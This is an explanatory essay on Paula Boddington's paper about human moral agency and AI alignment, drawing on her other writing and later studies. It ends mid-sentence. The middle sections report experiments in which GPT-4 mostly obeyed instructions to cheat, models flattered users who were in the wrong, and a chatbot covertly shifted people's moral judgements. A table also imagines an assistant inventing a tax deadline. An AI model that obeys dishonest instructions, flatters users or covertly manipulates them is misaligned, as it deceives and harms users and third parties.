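# Paula Boddington's paper "AI and moral thinking" on living well with machines

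## What the paper is and what it argues

*AI and moral thinking* (2020) is a three-page opinion paper by the philosopher Paula Boddington, subtitled "how can we live well with machines to enhance our moral agency?" Moral agency is the ability to think and act morally, and Boddington holds that people should never give it up to machines. She accepts that artificial intelligence (AI) systems should act in line with human values, the aim known as AI alignment, but thinks this is not enough, because the people who supply the values are fallible. She hopes that AI, used as a tool, could help them do better. Most of the paper explains why the question in the subtitle matters, and less of it is spent on an answer.

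The journal AI and Ethics received Boddington's paper on 16 September 2020, accepted it two days later and put it online on 6 October. It appears on pages 109 to 111 of the journal's first volume, in an issue dated May 2021, so some catalogues give its year as 2021. The paper is labelled "Opinion Paper" and has no reference list. Boddington cites no studies and names no opponents, introducing rival views with "some have argued". She closes by welcoming the new journal. Readers who want the reasons behind a claim often have to look for them in her other writings.

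### The work that led to it

Boddington, who has degrees in philosophy, psychology and law, was at New College of the Humanities in London when the paper appeared. She had previously worked in Oxford's computer science department on a project about codes of ethics for AI, funded by the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with extreme risks from technology. In a profile of the project, *Towards a Code of Ethics in Artificial Intelligence with Paula Boddington*, Davey (2017) quotes her as saying that one key issue is "what happens when AI replaces or supplements human agency". She also told Davey that codes of ethics in professions such as engineering assume that practitioners have reasonable control over what they make. AI strains that assumption because even its developers cannot always explain or predict what a system does.

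The project's main product was a short book, *Towards a Code of Ethics for Artificial Intelligence* (2017), on how to write workable codes and what the people writing them could learn from other professions. Several themes of the later paper already appear in Chapter 2, which has sections on whether people can put all their key values into words, whether moral progress exists, moral agents, and moral motivation. When Lofthouse (2018), in *Rage for and Against the Machine*, suggested that two pages were hardly enough to settle the question of moral progress, Boddington replied that the aim was to open up a conversation, not to provide answers, which could also be said of the paper.

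Her essay for the magazine Aeon, *Moral technology* (2019), opens with a short story. A five-year-old is cutting out biscuits badly with his grandmother and tells the family robot to take over. The robot soon does it perfectly. The boy goes on using it for such tasks and grows up clumsy with his hands. When he presents the biscuits to his parents as his own work, one of them silently thinks he is a cheat. The story contains two worries, one about a skill that never develops and one about whose achievement the biscuits are. Boddington extends both from baking to thinking. The story illustrates what she fears, but she offers no measurements of lost skill to show how often it happens.

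In the Aeon essay, Boddington grants that self-driving cars have a real advantage. They can all share the data from each accident, whereas a human driver may learn little from a crash and other drivers learn nothing. She explains that this is an easy case because almost everyone agrees that crashes are bad, and they are simple to count. Medicine is harder because a treatment with a lower chance of success may suit a particular patient better, all things considered, and more data will not settle whether it does. She argues that pooling information in the way that makes cars safer would undermine the independence that people value in a jury.

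In the spring of 2020, during the coronavirus lockdown, Boddington wrote *The ethics of AI and the moral responsibility of philosophers* for The Philosophers' Magazine. In much of it, she criticizes her own profession. Philosophers, she writes, too often take a ready-made set of principles from medical ethics, add one or two more, and apply the result to AI. She also attacks the idea that researchers could settle the ethics of AI by surveying people to find the values they share and programming those values into machines. Even if that worked, she says, ethics would still require people to explain themselves to others and listen to the reply. This essay comes closest to giving the reasons that the opinion paper leaves out.

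Boddington later treated the subject at greater length in *AI Ethics: A Textbook* (2023), which has 522 pages. She told Warburton in *Ethics for Artificial Intelligence Books* that it grew out of teaching on a master's course. By then she was at the University of West London, in a research group that studies the hospital care of people with dementia.

### Moral agency and AI alignment

Nyholm, Kasirzadeh and Zerilli, in *Contemporary Debates in the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), describe agency as the ability to act, make decisions and engage in practical reasoning. Moral agency is that ability applied to questions of right and wrong. Boddington never explicitly defines it, but she lists what people can do well or badly: recognising that a situation raises a moral question, analysing the question, reaching a judgement and acting on it. She also includes responsibility, which she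 thinks stays with a person who hands a decision to a machine. Together, these elements make moral agency the capacity to notice moral questions, judge them, act on the judgement and answer for the result.

For example, a manager writing a reference for a likeable but careless employee *notices* a moral question when they realise that a kind sentence about reliability would mislead the next employer. The manager *judges* by weighing loyalty to the employee against honesty towards a stranger and deciding to leave the sentence out, then *acts* by leaving it out while the employee waits across the desk. If the employee later asks why the reference was so lukewarm, the manager has to *answer* by giving reasons, listening to the employee, and perhaps admitting a mistake.

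Boddington gives the last part the least space in the paper, but the most in her other work. In the 2017 part of the interview with Warburton, she points out that nobody has to justify choosing coffee over tea, while someone who pushes another person down the stairs needs a very good reason. In her view, calling something a moral issue is partly saying that the people involved owe an explanation.

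Other philosophers use the term more narrowly. *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (2020), a survey of attempts to build machines that behave ethically, quotes the philosopher Kenneth Himma's definition of a moral agent as an agent with the capacities to choose freely, to deliberate about what one ought to do, and to understand and apply moral rules correctly in paradigm cases. A being either meets this definition or does not. Boddington also needs something that comes in degrees, because she writes that people's moral agency is "a given" and, in the same sentence, that it is very unreliable. These claims are consistent if the status of moral agent is given but people's skill in exercising their agency varies. Her warnings about erosion must then mostly concern the skill. Someone who lets an app choose which charity to support is still a moral agent by Himma's definition, but after years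 of this may be worse at telling a good cause from a bad one. On free choice, Boddington mentions the view that human agency is an illusion and puts that debate aside.

AI alignment means making AI systems act in accordance with what people intend or value. The standard example of failure comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who imagined a superintelligent machine instructed to make paperclips. Because it follows its instructions literally instead of doing what people wanted, it makes as many paperclips as possible and eventually turns people into paperclips too.

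Boddington's own description of alignment has two parts. People should control AI, not the other way round, and AI should not produce decisions at odds with the moral judgements of those who use it or those subject to its decisions. The second part is hard to satisfy because these two groups may disagree. For example, a landlord who screens applicants with an AI system and a family it turns down may have such different ideas of what is fair that no decision will agree with both. Boddington does not discuss such conflicts.

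### The argument in six steps

Boddington does not number the steps and returns to some of them more than once. In logical order they run as follows.

1. **Agency, including moral agency, is central to the value of human beings.** This is an assertion, and Boddington introduces it openly as a starting point. The Philosophers' Magazine essay goes a little further. There she objects that consequentialism, the family of theories that judge actions by their outcomes, cannot even take up the question of whether it matters that a person and not a machine did something. That gives a reason to look beyond outcomes. It does not yet show that agency is what one finds there.

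2. **AI is a tool and should not diminish human agency; ideally it should enhance it.** This too is mostly assertion, with help from a comparison to a hammer, which extends a person's strength but still takes some strength and skill to use. The wording shifts between fact and demand. Early on, "Computers, even those with artificial intelligence, are our tools"; two pages later, "AI should be a tool." Only the demand is safe, since Boddington had written a few months earlier that people find AI most troubling when it threatens to become more than a tool they can control.

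3. **Alignment is right, but it assumes that people know what their moral goals and values are.** The first half follows from steps 1 and 2. For the second half Boddington does argue, briefly: moral attitudes have changed so much, and some of them so fast, that today's are unlikely to be the final ones. She adds that habitual use of AI could itself warp the values to which its makers are trying to align it.

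4. **Human moral agency is unreliable.** The support here is an appeal to broad agreement. Accounts of human nature from philosophy, theology and science differ in a great many ways, Boddington says, yet moral weakness keeps turning up in them. She illustrates the point with Adam blaming Eve and Eve blaming the serpent. Few readers will dispute the claim, though it leaves open which weaknesses matter most when people use AI.

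5. **So the ethics of AI must also study how people form moral judgements and act on them.** This is the main conclusion, and the best-argued step. If alignment takes its target from human values, then the quality of the target depends on how people arrive at those values; and since people often know what is right and still fail to do it, good values alone are not enough. Boddington sums the task up as asking "how to align humans with human values". She wants philosophers, psychologists, anthropologists, sociologists and theologians to work on it in close partnership with people who know the technology.

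6. **AI may help people become better moral agents in specific, limited ways.** Boddington puts this forward as a hope. Her one concrete suggestion is that AI, which shares information quickly and easily, might reduce the failures of communication behind many disasters and institutional scandals, and she phrases it as a question.

A passage on medical ethics gives step 5 some further support. Some writers take medical ethics as a model for the ethics of AI. Boddington agrees that there is much to learn from it, but sees two differences. First, medicine aims mainly at health, which is plainly a benefit, whereas AI reaches into every area of life, so asking whether it does good soon means asking what kind of life people want. Second, autonomy in medical ethics has largely meant protecting patients from doctors' power, but with AI the machine's autonomy is in question as well as the person's.

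The six steps do not all depend on one another. Someone who cares only about results could reject step 1 and still accept steps 3 to 5, because poor human judgement will lead to poor instructions for machines. But the rule that people must never hand over their moral agency depends mainly on step 1, for which the paper gives no argument. Taken alone, step 4 even counts against the rule, because if people are such unreliable judges, a more reliable machine might seem the obvious replacement.

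### Reception

The paper seems to have drawn no direct reply. Searches for its title and identifier turn up only library records. The closest thing to an exchange came in 2026 and concerns the paper's passage on medical ethics. A volume edited by Nyholm, Kasirzadeh and Zerilli pairs a chapter by Boddington on that subject with one by the philosopher Thomas Grote. According to Shea's (2026) review of the volume, Boddington argues that AI raises many of the same issues as other fields but makes them harder, through its scale, its lack of settled professional and legal practices, and its effects on people's own agency. Grote goes further and finds the principles that many bioethicists rely on largely useless for AI, because the problems are of a different type.

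Objections to the paper's main claims therefore have to come from the wider debate, which has grown a good deal since 2020. Poszler and Lange (2024), in *The Impact of Intelligent Decision-Support Systems on Humans' Ethical Decision-Making*, reviewed the research on how advice from software affects people's ethical decisions. Telakivi, Kokkonen and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Extended Moral Agency?*, treat a person and an AI aid as one system and conclude that the aid can widen or undermine the person's moral agency. Landes, Voinea and Uszkai discuss the risk that people who use AI systems designed to give moral advice will lose their own skill in moral judgement. They propose that such systems should inspire people to act well instead of telling them what to do.

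## The argument against handing moral decisions to machines

Moral outsourcing means letting a machine make a moral decision in a person's place. Boddington argues that people should not do this, because their moral agency matters too much to give away. She also argues that in one sense they cannot, because handing a decision to a machine is itself a decision, and whoever makes it remains "ultimately responsible". She does not object to AI helping people with moral decisions, but says that everything depends on how it helps.

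People who outsource a moral decision remain responsible for it, but they don't exercise judgement in making it. A rule against outsourcing can therefore make sense even though nobody can get rid of responsibility. Suppose a head teacher lets a program decide which pupils to exclude. When a mother asks why her son is out of school, the head owes her reasons but has none to give, because the head never weighed the boy's behaviour against the safety of his classmates. The head may not have noticed that the boy's father had just died. In her essay for The Philosophers' Magazine, Boddington adds that a full record of the steps an AI took might be too complicated to help anyone understand the result.

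Boddington's claim about responsibility needs more argument, though. A patient who chooses a surgeon carefully is responsible for the choice but not for the surgeon's mistakes. Someone who relies on a well-tested machine might likewise be responsible for relying on it without deserving blame for each mistake it makes. One possible difference is that a surgeon can take the blame and a machine cannot, so more of it falls on the user, but Boddington does not say this. She also writes throughout of what "we" decide, but a clerk whose employer installed the system did not choose to outsource anything. Her claim works best for people who freely choose to rely on a machine, and even for them it is a stronger reason to think they owe an explanation than to think they are to blame.

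### Three human weaknesses

Boddington also gives a psychological reason for the rule. People like to escape responsibility, see things in ways that favour themselves, and are easy to manipulate. A machine that makes moral decisions could reinforce all three weaknesses. She offers no evidence beyond common experience, but researchers have since run experiments that are relevant to each.

The experiments on escaping responsibility, reported by Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, used a dice game. Participants watched ten die rolls in private and earned one US cent for each spot reported, so they could earn more by reporting higher numbers than the real ones. Of those who made their own reports, 95% were honest. Others had to leave the reporting to a machine, and their honesty depended on how they instructed it. About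 75% were honest when they had to specify which number the machine should report for each roll, and about half when they picked example data to train it on. When they only had to turn a dial towards "maximize accuracy" or "maximize profit", 12–16% were honest. The results were similar in a second experiment, among people who could have made the reports themselves but chose to delegate.

Köbis and colleagues think that a vague goal lets people profit from cheating without having to ask for it. This helps reconcile Boddington's two claims, because people may act as though responsibility had passed to a machine even if it cannot. The people who turned the dial were just as responsible for the false reports as someone who typed a six, but they behaved as if they were not.

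That reading goes a little beyond the data. The researchers measured cheating, and they found no clear pattern when they asked participants about their moral emotions. Machines also may not be the problem. In a later version of the game, people wrote instructions in ordinary language for either a human or an AI agent. About a quarter asked for some dishonesty, and there was no evidence that they asked machines for more of it. The difference was also small in a game about declaring income for tax, where people on average meant a machine to declare 82.9% of their income and a human to declare 85.0%. Vague instructions seem to cause most of the cheating, although it is easier to be vague with a machine that has a dial. The stakes were also tiny, since nobody could earn more than 60 cents from ten rolls.

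The human and AI agents differed much more than the instructions they received. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development, which led the research, reports in its press release, *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, that 42% of human agents complied when the instructions in the dice game called for outright cheating, compared with 93% for GPT-4. In the tax game, the figures were 26% and 61%. The human agents held back even though complying would have earned them a bonus. The project included 13 studies with more than 8,000 people, but the AI models it tested (GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3) are now several generations old, and current ones may behave differently.

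An AI model that agrees with people who see things in their own favour reinforces that bias. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter its user more than the facts justify. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, compared 11 models with human advisers and found that the models endorsed the user's actions 49% more often. They also selected 2,000 posts from an online forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly, using only posts where the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong. The models sided with the poster in 51% of cases. The Decoder, a technology news site, describes one example in which someone had hung their rubbish on a tree in a park that had no bins. The most popular human reply explained that visitors were supposed to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o praised the person's intention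 to clean up and called it unfortunate that the park had not provided bins.

The team then tested how such answers affect people. In one experiment, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with GPT-4o, which was instructed either to treat the user's behaviour as justified or to treat it as unjustified. After eight rounds, people who had talked to the agreeable version felt 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to apologise or make amends. They also rated its answers more highly and were 13% more inclined to use it again. The effects on judgement were larger in two experiments in which 1,605 people imagined themselves in someone else's dispute. In one of these, the researchers told some readers that the advice came from a person and others that it came from an AI, and the advice swayed both groups equally.

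Without a neutral version for comparison, nobody can tell how much of the gap came from flattery and how much from criticism. In the experiment with real conflicts, nobody knows who was at fault, so some of the people who came away more confident may have been right. The imagined disputes avoid this problem because the forum had already judged the person to be in the wrong. All the participants lived in the United States, and the main results concern what they said they would do. An earlier version of the paper, by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), covers two of the three experiments, with 1,604 people. It dates the tests of the 11 models to between March and August 2025, and newer models may flatter less.

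These participants asked for advice but made the decision themselves. The results therefore count against taking bad advice at least as much as against moral outsourcing. Boddington welcomes AI as an aid, so she has to worry about both.

There is less evidence on manipulation. Boddington imagines an AI that "understands" people so well that it can work on their emotions. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, tested something milder. They asked 53 young adults in Hong Kong to rate on a nine-point scale how immoral eight acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. Participants then discussed four of the acts, for five minutes each, with a chatbot secretly instructed to push high ratings down and low ratings up. Instead of discussing the other four, they chatted about harmless topics, such as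 whether they preferred cats or dogs.

On average, the high ratings fell from 7.5 to 7.0 and the low ones rose from 3.2 to 4.4. Two weeks later, the 47 people who took part again gave average ratings of 6.8 and 4.7. Participants found the persuasive chatbot and the harmless one equally likeable and convincing. Teng and colleagues conclude from this that participants did not notice the attempt to influence them, though the evidence is indirect. The conversations had little consistent effect on how severely people wanted to punish the wrongdoers.

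The claim that the changes last is weaker than the title suggests. When people repeat a rating, extreme answers tend to drift towards the middle, which is also where the chatbot was pushing them. In the supplement, the researchers report that high ratings of acts people had *not* discussed also fell by the follow-up. The evidence for the immediate change is stronger, because those ratings had stayed steady on the day. Even so, five minutes of thinking about an act might change someone's mind without any chatbot. The chatbot in the experiment, which ran on the Chinese model Doubao 1.5 Pro, mostly asked questions and raised considerations such as foreseeable harm or the pressure the wrongdoer was under. A good friend might do the same, but the chatbot hid its aim, which a friend would not usually do.

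### Moral outsourcing in ordinary use

Experiments show what can happen but give little evidence of how often it does. To find out, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, studied 1.5 million conversations with the chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers were at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. To protect privacy, they had an AI model classify the conversations for three risks: that users would come to believe false things, make value judgements that were not really their own, or act against their own values.

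The second risk, and the closest to moral outsourcing, is that people leave moral judgements to the chatbot. In severe cases they do so systematically. Some users repeatedly asked Claude whether they were in the wrong or whether a partner was manipulating them. Claude confidently called people "toxic" or "narcissistic", and users seldom questioned these verdicts.

Severe cases of each kind occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. Risk depends heavily on the subject. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried at least a moderate risk of some kind, compared with less than 1% of those about software. The most common severe risk, false beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, which would be about 76,000 a day for a chatbot with 100 million daily conversations.

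These figures measure potential harm. Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs of actual harm, such as users regretting a message Claude had written for them. They found some, at still lower rates, but no case where a user had clearly adopted a value judgement that was not their own. Such a case would be hard to spot, since the researchers saw each conversation separately and people may never come back to say they regret something. The data come from one company's chatbot, and the AI model that classified them makes mistakes.

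In a separate set of more than 500,000 user-rated conversations, the riskier ones got more approval than average. This agrees with what Cheng and colleagues found about flattery. Companies use people's ratings to train their models, so they could end up rewarding the behaviour that Boddington fears.

Sharma and colleagues do not share all of her concerns. They see nothing wrong with deferring to someone else as long as people's beliefs stay accurate and their judgements and actions stay true to their own values. By this standard, someone who lets Claude decide whether to forgive a friend loses nothing if they would have reached the same answer alone, whereas Boddington thinks they still lose something because they did not make the judgement themselves.

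### If people are so unreliable, why not hand over?

The more unreliable people are, the stronger the case for replacing them with machines. If the staff of a benefits office turn down deserving claimants when they are tired or prejudiced, and a machine would make fewer such mistakes, letting it decide would treat claimants more fairly. Boddington accepts this kind of reasoning for self-driving cars, which avoid the mistakes people make when they are too tired to drive or too vain to wear glasses. It is not obvious why moral decisions should be different.

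Present-day chatbots may be poor candidates, since the experiments revealed faults in the machines as well as in the people, but that reply holds only until the faults are fixed. Boddington answers the objection by treating human weakness as a reason for caution, because people who want to be rid of responsibility will be too ready to believe that a machine deserves it. This is a good reason for somebody with nothing to gain to test the machine thoroughly, but not a reason to reject a machine that passes.

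Boddington responds to the objection more directly in her essay for Aeon. She imagines a computer that reaches more accurate verdicts than juries, and argues that there would still be reasons to keep juries. They are an independent check on powerful people, and they sometimes refuse to convict a defendant who has clearly broken the law because they feel a conviction would be unjust. Boddington thinks it will be a long time before a machine has the "moral backbone" to do that. The results of the dice game give her some support, since more than half of the human agents failed to carry out an order to cheat, while GPT-4 usually obeyed.

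Boddington admits that a critic might say juries need to be independent only because people are unreliable, and that an accurate machine would solve the problem. She replies that it is "utterly utopian" to expect vested interests and imbalances of power to disappear. She suggests that a fast appeals system would be a better remedy for wrong verdicts.

This is a strong argument for keeping people in courtrooms, where the state has power over the defendant, but it is weaker in private life. A woman deciding whether her father should move into a care home is not acting as a check on anybody, although the company behind her chatbot may have its own interests. Appeals could correct a machine's mistakes as well as a jury's. The freedom to ignore the law has also allowed prejudiced juries to acquit guilty people. In the essay, Boddington says only that perhaps we want to hand verdicts over to an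 AI, "but perhaps not". In the paper, eighteen months later, she says that people should never give up their moral agency to machines.

Her other reply, made in The Philosophers' Magazine, is that people owe one another explanations, and this applies to private life too. If the father asks his daughter why he has to leave his house, "the chatbot said so" is a bad answer even when the chatbot is right. She owes him her reasons and a chance to dispute them.

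But she could ask the chatbot for its reasons, think them over, and give him the ones she accepts. She would then be using her own judgement with a machine's help, which Boddington allows. Being answerable therefore rules out blind deference but still allows heavy reliance on machines. Keeping people answerable can also do harm. If keeping human juries meant that more innocent people went to prison, someone would have to say how many wrongful convictions would be too many, and Boddington doesn't say.

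## The argument that aligning AI with today's values is not enough

Boddington wants AI to fit people's moral judgements, but in the same sentence she sums up alignment as making sure that "AI does what we want it to do". These two aims can conflict, because people often want things that they or others think are wrong.

The philosopher Iason Gabriel, of the AI company DeepMind, drew finer distinctions in the same year. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) lists six things that an AI system could follow. Suppose Ruth and her brother have inherited a house, and she tells an AI assistant to get him to sell her his half for £100,000 by Friday. He does not know that his half is worth £150,000.

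| What the assistant follows | What it does |
|---|---|
| Ruth's instructions | Gets the signature by Friday, if necessary by inventing a tax deadline |
| Her intentions | Makes her brother a polite offer, since she never meant it to lie |
| Her revealed preferences (what her behaviour suggests she prefers) | Opens at £90,000, because she always haggles |
| Her informed preferences (what she would want if she were rational and knew the facts) | Drops the purchase when it learns that the roof is about to collapse |
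| Her interests | Advises her not to bargain with him at all, because a quarrel would hurt her more than the money would help |
| Values | Tells her that her brother ought to know what his half is worth |

The assistant considers what Ruth owes her brother only in the last row. Even there, Gabriel points out that an AI can only follow what people *believe* about right and wrong. If Ruth believes that everyone should look out for themselves in a bargain, an assistant that follows her values will keep quiet, while one that follows her neighbours' values may speak up.

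Boddington thinks alignment is not enough because those beliefs can be mistaken. Her objection is strongest against building fixed moral values into machines. An assistant that follows Ruth's intentions will repeat her mistakes, but it will change if she changes her mind, while a machine with the morals of 2020 built in will not.

Alignment researchers already knew about this problem. Gabriel, whose paper was accepted three weeks before Boddington submitted hers, writes that AI "cannot be made ethical just by learning from people's existing choices", since people could be wrong. He also distinguishes between minimal alignment, which keeps AI within some plausible set of human values and avoids unsafe outcomes, and maximal alignment, which aims at the best values. Boddington's point that alignment assumes clear moral goals is true of the maximal kind, but minimal alignment can rule out acts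 such as poisoning a reservoir without a complete moral theory.

### The argument from moral progress

Boddington argues that anyone who wants to program our ethics into machines may be tacitly assuming that our ethics has reached its final form. Some attitudes have changed very quickly, so they are unlikely to have stopped changing now. It would be "too much of a coincidence" if we happened to live in what she calls "Peak Moral Times". The assumption is tempting because past mistakes, such as denying women the vote or hanging people for stealing a sheep, look so obvious.

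The sheep show what is at stake. An AI judge perfectly aligned with the people who hanged sheep thieves would have hanged them too.

However, change alone does not show that present values are wrong. A society whose values change rapidly might be correcting an old mistake, which would leave it with fewer to correct. The argument would be better if it started from the fact that people in the past were often sure of values that now look terrible. We have no special reason to think that our own confidence is more reliable. This version still relies on present values to condemn past ones, but that is not a serious problem, because someone can be certain that hanging sheep thieves was wrong and uncertain about a great deal else.

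People's values might also already be in decline. Boddington fears that technology is eroding people's moral abilities, and in her essay for The Philosophers' Magazine she suggests that it might affect their values too. Technology favours speed, efficiency and scale, and people may start to treat these as good in general. She quotes the group AI4People, which promises in a report that AI will let people do "more, better, and faster", and replies that more and faster are not always better. People don't want a friend's funeral to be more efficient, for example. If values are getting worse in this way, a machine that preserved today's values might benefit people.

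Boddington does not say which present values are mistaken. A developer who knows only that some probably are cannot tell whether to change what a chatbot says about eating meat or euthanasia. The argument does give developers a reason to make an AI's values easy to revise, although Boddington does not draw that conclusion.

Writing in The Philosophers' Magazine, Boddington argues against the belief that we can now "get the ethics right". She had by then counted 53 sets of AI ethics guidelines, and some people thought that a list of values such as safety, privacy and transparency had settled the main questions, leaving only the engineering. She agrees that the engineering is essential, because transparency is no use if nobody can achieve it. But she thinks ethics also requires people to keep asking whether their decisions are right, so even a correct list would not be enough. Developers still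 have to build some values into a product before the debate ends, and she offers no advice on how to choose them.

### Learning values by watching people

In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell suggests that developers let machines work out human values from what people do, instead of writing those values down. The machines would serve human preferences but never be sure what those preferences were, so they would keep checking. In her 2023 interview with Warburton, Boddington calls this a good approach in general. It would be as if the enchanted broom in The Sorcerer's Apprentice stopped to ask, "Are you sure you want me to do this?"

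Boddington objects that behaviour is a poor guide to what people want. Someone who reaches for another doughnut might prefer, all things considered, to leave it and still fit into a dress. Philosophers call a preference about one's own preferences "second-order", and an observer would have trouble telling which of a person's preferences are second-order.

Gabriel adds two difficulties. First, the same behaviour fits many sets of goals, a problem that Russell helped to describe in 2000. Second, people who have had few opportunities may learn to want very little, and a machine that served the preferences they showed would help to keep their opportunities limited. Russell's machine could deal with the doughnut by asking, but asking would not help much with the second difficulty, because someone who has learned to want little may sincerely say so.

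Boddington also doubts Russell's view that value comes entirely from human preferences. She gives no argument in the interview, but the disagreement affects her case about moral progress. If value comes only from preferences, giving women the vote can look like a change of taste instead of the correction of a mistake. Russell could reply that people would have wanted it sooner if they had been better informed. This reply works only if better information would have changed their minds, but a sheep farmer who knows all the facts may still want thieves to hang.

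### Aligning humans with human values

The person with the doughnut knows what they want to do but fails to do it. Such failures are one reason Boddington wants the ethics of AI to cover how people form their values and act on them. She welcomes efforts to teach computer science students more ethics, provided the teaching goes beyond a brief look at codes and regulations.

Her phrase for the whole task, "how to align humans with human values", could mean helping people live up to the values they already have or helping them find better ones. If today's values are partly wrong, doing only the first could make things worse. For example, suppose a juror believed that sheep thieves should hang but lost his nerve and voted to acquit. Helping him live up to his values would have led to the thief's death.

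Boddington clearly wants better values too, since she says that people must always consider that they may be wrong. Studying how people reach moral judgements will help them find better values only if we can tell a good method from a bad one. Sometimes we can, even when nobody knows the right answer. For example, a housing committee that refuses to hear from the tenants it plans to evict is using a bad method, whatever it decides. But careful people can still reach terrible conclusions, and Boddington says little about how to prevent this.

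### Why medical ethics is too narrow a model

Writers on AI often borrow four principles from medical ethics: autonomy, beneficence (doing good), non-maleficence (avoiding harm) and justice. Boddington thinks the first two are much harder to apply outside medicine.

In The Philosophers' Magazine, Boddington argues that technology may alter how people form and satisfy their desires. A lonely widower with an AI companion, for example, may feel happier but stop seeing his neighbours. Whether that is good for him depends on what kind of life he should want, and his own opinion may not settle the matter, because the companion may have changed what he wants. A surgeon and a patient who needs a new hip usually agree that walking without pain would be a benefit, but there is no such agreement about the companion.

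Autonomy is also harder to protect. A patient can refuse an operation, but the widower may lose some of his autonomy without anyone overruling him, if he gradually stops making plans that the companion hasn't suggested.

The contrast is less sharp than Boddington makes it. Doctors and families also disagree about what counts as a benefit, especially near the end of life, and she admits that medical ethics has examined autonomy closely. Her examples are a good reason to think harder about the four principles, but not to abandon them.

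### Who controls the humans?

Boddington says there is good reason for people to have ultimate control of AI, then asks, "But who controls the humans?" She leaves the question open, but she describes the danger more clearly in her essay for The Philosophers' Magazine. Writing in lockdown, she noticed that, apart from the view from her window, almost everything she could learn about the world came through software run by "an alarmingly small number of people". The rest of humanity has little say over what those people do.

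If people need aligning, someone has to decide which values to align them with. Because reasonable people disagree about morality, Gabriel thinks the main task in aligning machines is to find a fair way of choosing principles that those people can all accept, instead of proving which moral theory is true. But a fair procedure would not be enough for aligning people. A company can retrain a chatbot whose values turn out badly, but a government that trained its citizens to hold approved values would be manipulating them, even if most had voted for it.

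Boddington avoids this danger by asking people to do "moral work on ourselves" through discussion and debate, which nobody needs to be in charge of. Discussion is also more promising than private reflection because people may see one another's faults more easily than their own. But the work is voluntary, and the few people who run the software have no particular reason to join in.

### Two alignment aims from 2026

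Two recent accounts of what AI should do come closer to Boddington's concerns. One is the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how it wants its models to behave. In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised it around five values, including human agency. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. OpenAI explains in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that models need to understand human intentions and values to use good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover.

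In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes a passage in which OpenAI says a model undermines human agency if it "privately decides what someone 'really' wants", or what a future society should choose. If a user is about to send an angry email, the model may point out that they could regret it, but it must not treat its guess about what they would eventually decide as a decision they have already made. In Gabriel's terms, the model can tell people what their informed preferences might be, but should not act on those preferences without permission.

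This gives Boddington much of what she wanted from AI as a tool. It does little to answer her question about control, because OpenAI writes the Spec and sets the limits within which developers and users give instructions. OpenAI says in *our approach to the model spec* that training models to obey only instructions that fit its own view of what is good for society would leave it "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". It already does some of this whenever it decides what a model must refuse. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that the company has asked the public where they disagree with the new Spec, but this does not give them a vote.

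Most of the rules are also defaults that developers and users can change. The new guidance on agency is one of these defaults, so a company that profits from dependent users might be able to turn it off. OpenAI admits that its models do not yet fully follow the Spec. Mowshowitz adds that the five values often conflict and that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they help little in hard cases.

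The other account is *Positive Alignment* (2026), a research proposal by Laukkonen, Krier and 14 colleagues, including people at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. It argues that alignment research has concentrated on preventing harm, much as psychology once concentrated on mental illness, and that a system can therefore be safe without doing anyone much good. It proposes AI that remains safe and also helps people flourish, with users and communities deciding what flourishing means for them. Boddington had also distinguished a "negative" strategy of avoiding disaster from a "positive" one of producing benefits, but she thought people would need to work on their own values even if both succeeded.

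Laukkonen and colleagues go further than OpenAI on control. They want many legitimate centres of oversight, so that no single institution decides what is good for everyone. They also distinguish guidance that people have agreed to from guidance that experts impose. A man might ask a chatbot to remind him, whenever he plans a weekend away, that he promised to visit his mother. This would help align him with his own values, and he would remain free to change the arrangement.

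Laukkonen and colleagues reject the idea that AI should satisfy every preference, appropriate or not, but they also want users and communities to choose the system's goals. They acknowledge that aligning humans with other humans "remains an outstanding issue". Suppose a father has thought carefully and wants a chatbot's help in persuading his daughter not to marry outside their religion. His careful thought would not show whether his values were good. He has agreed to the guidance, and his community may support him, but his daughter has not agreed to any of it.

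## How AI might strengthen moral judgement

Boddington compares the help AI might give with moral decisions to advice from a friend. She says people who want moral advice should ask someone rather different from themselves, perhaps calmer or less timid, with different experiences. But they would diminish their own moral agency if they blindly did what the friend said, and there are some friends nobody should consult about certain dilemmas.

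Suppose a timid nurse sees a senior colleague skip a safety check. A bolder friend might point out that her fear of a row is making the lapse seem less serious than it is. If the nurse sees that this is true, she will probably recognise the same fear next time. But if she reports the colleague only because her friend told her to, she will have to ask her friend again next time.

Unlike the nurse, a chatbot has no senior colleagues to fear, which could make it useful. But Richter (2026), in *Limitations of Computational Morality*, points out that good friends and teachers sometimes disapprove of our ideas, and that people need this resistance to develop critical judgement. Sycophantic chatbots do not provide it. Richter adds that schools have assessments and other checks, but someone who talks to a chatbot alone may have nobody to question its advice.

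### Artificial moral advisors

Boddington does not say how to build a machine that advises people as a good friend would. Other philosophers have proposed designs for artificial moral advisors, AI systems that give people moral advice. The aim is moral enhancement, which means improving people's moral judgement or action.

In *The artificial moral advisor* (2018), Giubilini and Savulescu proposed a system that would recommend the best action according to the user's own principles. They modelled it on the philosopher Roderick Firth's "ideal observer", an imaginary judge who is disinterested, dispassionate and consistent. Experts would set some limits, so that the system never recommended killing or stealing. The advice might also lead users to rethink their principles. *Artificial Moral Advisors* (Liu, Moore and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of someone who wants to be more altruistic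 and learns that this would mean giving away most of their disposable income.

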